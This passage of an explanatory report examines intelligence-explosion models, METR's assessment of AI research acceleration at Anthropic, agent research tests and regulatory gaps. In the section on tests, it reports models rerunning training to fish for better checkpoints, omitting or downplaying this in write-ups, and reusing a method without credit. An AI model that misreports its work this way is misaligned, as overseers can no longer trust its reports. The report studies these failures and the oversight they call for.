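Ho and Whitfill also tried a different measure of research effort, based on OpenAI's staff and computing power since late 2022. Over that period, software efficiency grew about threefold a year, computing power 3.7-fold and staff 2.3-fold. They gave computing power two-thirds of the weight because it accounts for about two-thirds of research spending. With these figures, r is about 0.96, just below the threshold.

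Neither measure includes all the relevant research. A count of language papers would miss the computer vision work that inspired a technique used in the transformer, the design behind today's language models. OpenAI's staff numbers leave out the academics whose ideas the company borrows. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than the companies, so including it would lower the measured growth in total research effort and raise the estimate of r.

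Other errors could make estimates of r too high or too low. Companies improved their software during years when they were also buying far more chips, and some of the best ideas, including the transformer, help much more in large training runs than in small ones. If the supply of chips stopped growing, better software might achieve less than it has so far, and the true r would be lower. Other simplifications could make the estimates too low. Most cover only pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text, and leave out later training and better tools. They also treat a smarter AI as equivalent to more copies of a weaker one. Chan and colleagues point out that even very many mediocre researchers may not replace one genius, in which case smarter AI would speed up research more than the model implies.

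The equation may not hold at such speeds. Economists have tested it on economies where research effort grows by a few percent a year, and an AI workforce of millions would be a far bigger jump. Chan and colleagues' central estimate for OpenAI alone is about 20 million AI researchers. They divide the 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) that its computers can generate in a day by the roughly 500,000 that a model uses to do a day's worth of research. They allow for the estimate being ten times too high or too low.

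The equation doesn't limit how many of those researchers can usefully work at once, so taken literally, it implies that an infinite workforce would make infinite progress immediately. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, a leading AI researcher, couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for their experiments to finish. They think more statistical work on existing data will add little, and would rather see companies give research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much each team achieves.

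### The time one round of the loop takes

If the doublings in the 17-month example continued forever, each taking 76% as long as the last, they would take less than 19 months in total. On a graph, the curve would rise towards a vertical line, which mathematicians call a singularity. Researchers who use such models generally expect the equation to stop describing reality before that point.

Ord shows that the vertical line results partly from the equation's form. If dA/dt is proportional to A × log(A), for example, software quality grows faster than any exponential but remains finite at every date. This could happen if the workforce grew in proportion to A and each researcher's output rose slowly with the size of the workforce. This is unlikely, because even mild duplication of effort or scarcity of ideas would prevent it.

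Ord's more important point is that the equation treats improvement as continuous, while real AI development happens in rounds. A company trains a model, puts it to work on research and uses the results to train the next one. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time. Each round adds a finite improvement, so reaching infinity in a finite time would take infinitely many rounds, which is possible only if the rounds keep getting shorter quickly enough. In a 1985 example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AIs doing research double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months, and infinitely many rounds fit into four years. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, there is no singularity, however large the improvement in each round.

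There probably is such a minimum. By the fourth doubling in the example, the software doubles every two months, which is less time than a three-month training run takes, and by the ninth it doubles every two weeks. If the same equation runs in three-month steps, with no benefit from an improvement until the step ends, progress reaches ten times its original pace after about 27 months instead of 17, still well within a single presidential term.

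Companies could also shorten the rounds by training an existing model further instead of starting again, or by using more efficient methods to reach a given level sooner. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence of how far either approach can go. Some rounds can already take only seconds, such as when an AI redesigns the software tools around a model, but Ord expects the gains from such redesigns to run out quickly unless the model itself improves too.

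Ord therefore thinks that an explosion could plausibly go through several phases. Progress first accelerates while AI replaces human work and the rounds get shorter. When the rounds can't get any shorter, progress then continues at a very fast but steady percentage rate, and it finally levels off as AI approaches some limit. This could be almost as hard for governments to deal with as a singularity, because a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

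It also means that officials couldn't confirm an explosion from a few months of data. Accelerating growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after is consistent with a singularity, extremely fast growth that never reaches one, or a spurt that is about to end. Ord suggests that governments could require leading companies to report their generation times.

### Chips for experiments

A shortage of chips for experiments would hold back a software-driven explosion less if extra thinking could easily replace extra experiments. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by choosing and designing experiments more carefully. If it is below 1, adding researchers helps less and less, and the supply of chips eventually limits progress.

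*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek split their spending between staff and chips at various points from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose. This suggests that chips and researchers can easily replace each other, with σ at about 2.6.

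Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments near the scale of the largest models instead of raw computing power. Those models kept growing, so each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, yet companies spent a larger share of their budgets on them. In this version σ is about zero, so extra researchers achieve almost nothing without more large experiments.

The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had to guess many of the wages. They also lacked separate figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always one-third as large as training computing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, though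 the two sources may define research and training differently. Assuming the wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio were the same for every company and year, but nobody has shown that it was.

Small differences in σ have large effects. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson considers a σ slightly above 0.8, at which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. If chips and labour carry equal weight in research, a σ of 0.5 lowers that ceiling to 2. The higher ceiling leaves plenty of room for a fast takeoff driven by software, which the lower one rules out.

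Chips could matter a great deal even if σ is exactly 1. There is then no ceiling, but Ho and Whitfill calculate that their estimates of r should be divided by three, which puts all of them below 1. In the 17-month example, this correction reduces r to about 0.46, and the nine doublings take more than 23 years.

More efficient algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips could run more of them. That doesn't remove the compute bottleneck if researchers must test ideas at the scale of the largest models, because the same algorithms also make training those models more efficient, which raises the scale a useful test must reach. Predicting from small experiments what will work in large ones would be a better solution. Researchers can already do this for some questions, and a large AI workforce might get much better at it. Chan and colleagues think there is too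 little evidence to say whether that would be enough.

A shortage of chips could also limit progress by constraining training itself. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if a company has enough computing power to use them. If the company stops adding chips, its models eventually stop improving, however good its algorithms are.

### Data and tasks that resist automation

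AI companies have relied heavily on text from the internet, and Chan and colleagues expect the supply to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even today's rate of progress. Human experts can write training examples, but may struggle to do so for a model that is better than they are. In mathematics and coding, developers get around this by letting a model make many attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. This method suits AI research well because an AI can change a training program, run it and measure the result. In fields such as biology, measuring the result may require slow and expensive experiments.

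An explosion might therefore be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues think that in the near term, AI is more likely to advance rapidly in software, mathematics and other work that a computer can check than in everything. Ord notes that AI could become perfectly reliable on the computer tasks behind METR's time-horizon measure and still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning. A narrow explosion would leave much of the economy unchanged for a while, especially because businesses adopt AI slowly. It could still be dangerous, since a computer can also check whether a hack has worked.

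Some improvements would also come in short spurts. Suppose that two steps each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI makes one of them almost free. The total cost falls by only about half, and it can't fall much further until the other step becomes cheaper too. Some steps have a natural limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

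Tasks that AI can't do at all have a similar effect. If research needs a fixed mix of tasks and AI does 90% of them instantly, a company can move its whole staff to the remaining 10% and get at most ten times as much done. If AI then learns to do 90% of those remaining tasks, the limit rises to 100 times. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes greater efficiency, which lets a company run more AI researchers on the tasks they can already do, from greater capability, which reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do. The standard equation combines both in a single number, A, and assumes that no human tasks are left. While some remain, one new AI skill may speed up research more than millions of extra AI copies would.

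The usual reply to concerns about bottlenecks is that AI keeps learning to do more tasks. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models two kinds of feedback: research in one sector helps research in others, and a richer economy pays for more research. In a simulation with full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors, growth reached a singularity within six years. This result holds despite bottlenecks if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. Chan and colleagues note that there are no data on which research tasks will be hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow the rest.

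### Whether the loop is already strong enough

AI research is only partly automated today, so the equation with E = kA doesn't yet apply. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if companies stopped hiring people and adding chips today. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and a software-driven intelligence explosion would require it.

They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score. From past data, they estimate that 1% more research effort eventually makes algorithms about 1% more efficient, which adds about 0.065 points to a model's score. The loop sustains itself only if those 0.065 points then raise research effort by at least 1%, or about 15% per full point. One point is the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

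The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made programmers more productive at all. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive. That is about 9% per point, compounded, whereas 15% per point would have made them about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues consider even the fourfold estimate very likely too high. It also covers only the work that people do, and research depends on computing power as well.

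But the 15% threshold is very uncertain too. It is based on algorithms becoming three times as efficient each year. Cunningham and colleagues also list a more recent estimate of ten times a year, which covers every stage of training. If that is right and research effort grew as they assume, the threshold falls to about 7%, and a gain of 9% per point would already exceed it. The gain per point is also rising, and the 9% is an average over more than a year, so the latest models may add more. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress probably isn't accelerating on its own yet but could be soon.

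### How long a takeoff would last

The pace of the *AI 2027* scenario comes from a different method. Its *Takeoff Forecast* divides the path to superintelligence into stages. For each stage, it estimates how long human researchers would need without AI, then how much AI would speed up the research (the "progress multiplier").

AI 2027 estimates that humans working alone would need 19 years to get from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one, which is vastly better than the best humans at AI research. They would need another 95 years to reach superintelligence in every field. AI 2027 forecasts that AI will speed up this work 25-fold at the start, 250-fold when the superintelligent researcher arrives and 2,000-fold at the end. That would compress 114 years into about nine months, from July 2027 to April 2028. The whole takeoff would last about a year, counting from the earlier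 point at which AI becomes a superhuman coder.

These estimates are very uncertain. The 80% interval for the 95 years runs from 2.4 years to a million years, and the interval for when superintelligence arrives runs from June 2027 to after 2100. The result also depends on speed-ups that a shortage of chips might prevent. If research sped up by at most 30 times, Davidson's ceiling, the same 114 years of research would take almost four years. A government would then have far more time to respond, though still little time to negotiate a treaty or set up a new agency.

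The AI Futures Project has since replaced this model with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put the full automation of coding three to five years later, largely because it assumed a smaller speed-up before automation is complete. This mainly changes when a takeoff starts rather than how long it lasts.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates a range of possible lengths for an explosion. Its paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* simulates the loop many times with the supply of chips fixed, varying how much research speeds up at full automation, the returns to research effort, and how far software can improve. The 17-month example leaves out the initial speed-up and starts from today's pace. If full automation made research three times as fast on the first day, the nine doublings would take less than six months.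 Forethought gives about a 60% chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

Those odds imply a much less extreme acceleration than *AI 2027*, in which more than a century of human research takes nine months. Three years of progress in one year would still put governments under severe pressure. At the pace of the past few years, a change as large as the one from the first version of ChatGPT to AI agents that write most of a company's code would happen between one annual budget and the next.

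Progress might also accelerate without a software-driven explosion, because AI can help design better chips and build more of them. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration on its own, improvements in chip technology about 65%, and the production of more chips about 80%. The loops most likely to sustain acceleration are also the slowest, so a takeoff that relied on them would give governments more time to act.

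## Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research

Cunningham and colleagues relied largely on public test scores and a staff estimate when they asked whether AI progress already sustains its own acceleration. In autumn 2026, METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, got a closer look by spending eleven weeks inside Anthropic. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5.

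### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Between August 12 and October 29, the team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR also saw staff surveys and test results for unreleased models, but did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

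METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. These tasks have a clear goal and an answer that someone can check. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main evidence that METR could publish comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

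The interval leaves out much of the uncertainty, because the estimate also depends on how METR analysed the scores. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this gap could exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, in which case some of the apparent acceleration isn't real. Anthropic may also tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, METR says, and then the higher figure could still be right for Anthropic.

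The result depends heavily on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's previous estimate was about 1.7, and that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the only change was one big jump. That jump came with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations in April 2026. Internal models released to staff since then have continued on the steeper trend.

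A one-off jump may still explain part of the acceleration. dprkay (2026), an anonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong, redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a large jump with Mythos, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace, fits the points quite well. The exercise is informal, but it shows that the graph has too few models to rule out curves with different implications. A one-off jump from a new type of model would not recur every year, whereas a faster pace of research might continue.

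METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. Other factors probably mattered more when the pace first picked up in late 2025. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

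### What Anthropic removed from the report

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said competitors could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. According to Bot Mutiny, METR saw but could not describe key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

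Outsiders can look at the index scores and argue about the trend, as dprkay did, but the redactions prevent them from examining the reasons for attributing 80% of the speed-up to AI, or for METR's conclusion that no obvious bottleneck will prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR says that readers must rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. It adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them.

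The assessment's independence was limited in other ways. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. One member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

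The assessment also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in a public August report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. It considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but thought a speedup above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

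A factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. According to Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" this condition. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the review and did not see the unredacted risk report, reads the public version as showing that Anthropic has already reached the threshold.

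### From doubled progress to a tenfold speed-up of labour

Doubling the pace of AI progress is a much smaller speed-up than the 25-fold and 250-fold ones in *AI 2027*, but Cotra argues that it implies AI is speeding up the work of the company's own researchers by about ten times. The argument has three steps, each with its own assumption.

The calculation assumes that a model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so the growth rates of the two add. Suppose that each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If the total doubles to four while training compute still contributes one, algorithms must now contribute three, so they are improving three times as fast as before. This result depends on how much of the earlier progress is assumed to have come from algorithms. If they had contributed two-thirds of it instead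 of half, they would now be improving 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three, partly because AI may not have caused the whole speed-up. If it caused 80%, the three in this example falls to 2.6.

The next step goes from algorithms to labour. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and AI has not given Anthropic more chips. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental computing power matter equally, so that

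progress in algorithms ∝ √(labour × chips for experiments)

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power is exactly 1 and the two have equal weight, doubling progress with the same chips takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. The assumption about elasticity is the least secure part of the argument. Ho and Whitfill gave computing power two-thirds of the weight in one of their calculations. With that weighting, the multiples rise to 8 and 27. They fall if labour has more than half the weight.

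Finally, Cotra allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so keeping progress at twice the old rate takes more and more labour. Anthropic can't hire people much faster than before, so AI has to supply the extra labour. Cotra estimates that after several months the necessary speed-up would be "maybe" tenfold, but says that substantially more or less is plausible.

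The result depends heavily on METR's starting figure. The table repeats the first two steps for different starting figures, assuming that algorithms and training compute used to contribute equally and that AI caused all of the acceleration. It leaves out the final adjustment for ideas getting harder to find.

| Speed-up of overall progress | Required speed-up of algorithmic progress | Required speed-up of labour |
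|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (low end of METR's range) | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 1.4 (index with all developers) | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 2 (METR's main estimate) | 3 | 9 |
| 3 (high end of METR's range) | 5 | 25 |

METR's range is compatible with researchers working less than three times as fast, or 25 times as fast. A tenfold speedup is a reasonable central guess, but nobody has measured it.

Cotra finds some support in informal reports from Anthropic staff that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. Such reports are weak evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it concluded that a staff survey about AI use showed little about the level of risk. It cited the small sample, coarse questions, problematic framing, and its own previous finding that people answer such questions inaccurately. Staff may also be thinking of the tasks where AI helps most.

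A tenfold speed-up in Cotra's sense would increase output more than a tenfold increase in staff, because ten people rarely get ten times as much valuable work done in an hour as one person. Cotra compares the effect to a time warp in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside. Anthropic probably could not have achieved that much extra speed by hiring, no matter how many people it added.

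The calculation also allows a comparison between Anthropic and the fictional OpenBrain, whose progress multiplier covers only algorithms. OpenBrain reaches 3x in January 2027. If Cotra's first step is right, Anthropic was at 2x to 3x by October 2026. Mowshowitz puts the real world several months ahead of the scenario. However, using the 1.4 from all developers gives a comparable figure of 1.8x, close to the 1.5x that OpenBrain reaches in early 2026.

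### What the companies count

Anthropic's figures show a much steeper rise than METR's. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, 2026) reports, citing the company's securities filing, that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024.

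Counting code exaggerates the gain in research. For the second quarter, Anthropic had reported that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity and not quality. The comparison with METR's estimate also suggests an exaggeration, because if code had been the main constraint on research, a 45-fold increase should have much more than doubled the pace of progress. Engineers who can produce code with little effort will also use it for things that were not worth writing before, such as one-off tools and extra checks.

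On September 6, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It also reported that its researchers were contributing code faster, running more experiments and giving agents harder tasks, at which the agents succeeded more often. Another of the company's internal measurements, highlighted in a summary by the Korean developer community PyTorchKR (2026), put the labour of agents at 3.1 times that of people.

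OpenAI warned that overall progress probably won't rise as fast as these measures, because research has many potential bottlenecks. People still set OpenAI's research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system. Its research is therefore still far from the closed loop in the equations, where AI does all the research.

A single demonstration can also sound more complete than it was. In July, OpenAI announced that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had carried out the later training of a smaller model, Luna. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol worked from a brief prompt, found a training configuration, selected the chips and ran the training script. Jason Liu, an OpenAI employee, later qualified the claim. The episode does not appear in the 81-page document that OpenAI published about the model's capabilities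 and risks.

These companies have reasons to describe their progress favourably, but they also know things that outsiders don't. Their figures are good evidence that AI now does a large amount of work in AI research, but they don't reliably show how much faster the research as a whole is going. METR's index estimate is better evidence of that, despite its wide range.

### Tests in which AI had to do the research itself

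Agents perform much worse when someone gives them a whole research problem. The research group Epoch AI built a test called InnovationEval around SDPO, a recent human-invented training method in which a model learns from its own previous mistakes. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) explain that each agent had 3,000 hours of computing time on AI chips and no internet access. It had to invent a method that would beat a strong existing one. The models had never seen the SDPO paper, so the researchers could compare the agents' inventions with SDPO.

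GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. But it made training much slower, and at equal training time the figure fell to 15%. Even that small improvement seems to have come from copying older techniques. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came up with a method that did not improve performance.

Both models also presented their results as better than they were. When they got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score higher, but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left them out of its write-up. A human who wanted to use this research would have had to check all of it.

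Epoch then tested newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra did best, by rebuilding part of SDPO without acknowledging it, but still fell short of the original. Claude Fable 5.1 started to rebuild the method but stopped after several failed experiments. Since these models had probably already seen the idea, their failures suggest that they also have difficulty turning an idea into a working result.

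Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents more freedom. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's work as they would any conference submission. They scored its two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

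The agents did all the engineering without help. They understood the questions and proposed ideas much like those of the human authors, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as important findings. Both abandoned their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and finished with more than half the $3,000 unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. In dozens of rounds, the reviewers never recommended accepting either paper.

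Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and might have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software and saw nearly all the same failures, which makes it less likely that a poor choice of model or tools caused them.

### How both sets of results can be true

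AI can make researchers much faster without being able to replace them. Kirgis and colleagues found that agents could do the engineering but lacked judgement about what to test, when to start again and when a result was good enough. At Anthropic and OpenAI, people supply that judgement and agents do much of the rest. METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

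Agents are also better suited to much of a company's research than to writing an original paper. Kirgis and colleagues list several cases in which agents beat human experts at improving a fixed score, for example by making a small language model train faster. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a shorter account of the same study, contrasts these easily verified tasks with open-ended research, where no automatic score shows whether an idea was worth pursuing. A company can make a lot of progress by improving hundreds of training scripts, datasets and pieces of chip software, even if its agents never have a new idea.

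Anthropic's researchers also had newer internal models than those in either study. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, guesses that AI companies use something like 10,000 times as much computing power on their AIs as outsiders do. These differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap, since GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 fell short even when they had probably seen the answer.

Even so, the failed tests are hard to reconcile with a very large speed-up of labour. A researcher with a fixed mix of tasks can work ten times as fast only if choosing questions, judging results and checking an agent's misleading write-up together take no more than a tenth of the time the whole job used to take. If they took a fifth, the researcher could work at most five times as fast. Researchers can partly get around this limit by changing how they work, for instance by running a hundred quick experiments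 instead of thinking carefully about ten. But the more often agents misreport their results, the more time people must spend checking them, and the less plausible Cotra's tenfold figure becomes.

### Whether the speed-up compounds

After doubling, the pace could stay constant or keep rising into an explosion. METR compared one period with another, so its estimate is mainly evidence that the pace changed, not that it is still rising. Cotra's warning that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year depends on the speed-up compounding.

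According to Tom Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026), progress can keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips only if better models add a lot of research labour, that labour adds to total research effort despite the shortage of chips, and that effort produces better models. Davidson thinks METR's result is most informative about the first condition, because a moderate rise in index scores seems to have brought a big increase in labour.

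The evidence about chips is more mixed. Davidson thinks a twofold speed-up rules out some economists' view that a shortage of computing power would cancel out almost any gain in labour. But a shortage of chips, or a reliance on algorithms that work only in larger training runs, could still slow research later.

Part of the recent progress in AI models came from reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, which gave researchers an unusually productive new area to work on. This suggests that more research effort can improve models more than expected, though the boost might be temporary. Davidson concludes that acceleration has become more likely but "still could go either way". Even without acceleration, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast, and he thinks society couldn't handle that either.

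Future index scores would help show whether AI's speed-up of research is compounding. On METR's graph, scores have recently risen by about 29 points a year. If they keep rising at that rate while training compute grows as before, AI's contribution is probably only offsetting the growing difficulty of research. If the rise accelerates, the speed-up is probably compounding.

### Progress outside well-specified tasks

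An index built from benchmarks may miss the abilities that matter most for automating research, and so understate progress. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz describes a model that Anthropic kept for internal use. It scored only 1.5 points above Claude Mythos 5 on the company's index, which he estimates is about a month of progress. But he saw a big jump from Mythos Preview's 54.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers.

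Benchmarks may overstate progress on ordinary work. Epoch AI tested models on tasks its employees do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and held them to the standards it expects of people. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. They point out that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that companies sometimes train models for the tests. A month later, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's own index, met the standard for an employee.

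Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement is also becoming harder as models improve. Once a model solves nearly every problem in a test, its score can hardly rise, and Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly close to that point. Scores might therefore level off while AI research continues to accelerate.

One possible supplement is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses information in text after the first stage of training. OpenAI published its record of this measure in November 2026, and Anthropic followed on December 4. But Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. A company could therefore make its models much better at AI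 research without changing their pretraining loss.

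## Reasons governments might respond too slowly

METR could estimate the speed-up at Anthropic because the company let METR's staff in, but Anthropic then redacted most of the best evidence. A government trying to detect a takeoff might know even less. After detecting one, officials would still have to agree on what it means, pass a law or issue an order, answer the argument that China won't wait, and find people able to enforce the new rules.

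### What officials can see

Customers, journalists, researchers and competitors start examining a model when a company releases it, but outsiders may not notice a better model that the company gives only to its own staff. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares how four sets of rules handle internal use: the EU's AI Act with its code of practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and a bill in the US Congress called the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. All four borrow from product safety law, which assumes that a company develops a product and then sells it, and that the danger starts with the sale.

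The bill in Congress has the widest gap. It would ban companies from deploying advanced AI that doesn't comply, but it defines deployment as giving someone outside the company access, so a company could use a very capable model internally for years without breaking the ban. The Department of Energy could demand code, training data and model weights, but only if it already knew which companies to ask.

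Laws in California and New York cover companies' internal use of AI models. Large developers must assess the risk of catastrophe from models they use "extensively" inside the company, and send the state a confidential summary every quarter. Neither law defines "extensively". The state receives no test results and has no independent way to check the summary. Each company also decides which changes to a model are big enough to report before the next summary. Kwon and Casper give the example of a model that a company assesses in January, then adjusts and connects to new tools every day through February. By March its abilities may be very different, although no single change seemed big enough to report.

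EU law probably covers a company's internal use of its AI models, but the company owes regulators a detailed report on a model only when it puts the model on the market. Before that, regulators mostly see a general description of the company's safety procedures.

Reporting deadlines also become less useful as research speeds up. If AI progress were ten times as fast as today, a quarterly report would cover as much progress as two and a half years bring now.

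Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on how much of their research AI does, and employees can leak what the companies leave out. But Chan and colleagues describe this voluntary reporting as incomplete and uneven, and a company can stop publishing figures whenever they become awkward.

Governments could fix their lack of information about AI companies with methods they already use in other industries. The US nuclear regulator keeps inspectors at power plants, and drug companies must submit their trial plans before testing begins. AI companies have real trade secrets to protect, but so do banks, and bank supervisors see confidential records. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research and how that affects human oversight. It suggests that companies report four of them to governments confidentially: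 the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, incidents in which AI subverts its developers' control, how companies divide their computing power, and how much of their research spending goes on capital rather than labour.

### Evidence that stays ambiguous

Even with good data, officials might not recognize an explosion. METR's estimate for Anthropic is the best available measurement, but its uncertainty is as large as the change officials would be trying to detect halfway through the 17-month explosion described earlier. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet precisely defined when an explosion starts.

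Officials have also heard repeated warnings about AI. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, counts at least one wave of public alarm about AI safety a year since 2023, when an open letter called for a pause on giant AI experiments. A minister who has seen several of these pass without a disaster has some reason to discount the next one.

Even people close to the technology changed their minds late. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, and that companies must now slow down. He had Anthropic's internal data and still didn't reach that view until September 2026, so most legislators will probably need longer.

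Governments can act before they are certain, as they do when they buy vaccines for pandemics that may never come. A modest chance of an intelligence explosion is enough to justify steps that impose little burden, such as reporting rules. But in a fast takeoff, the decision that matters may be whether to stop a company's most valuable research, and stopping it is harder to justify on the same evidence.

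### The many places a bill can stop

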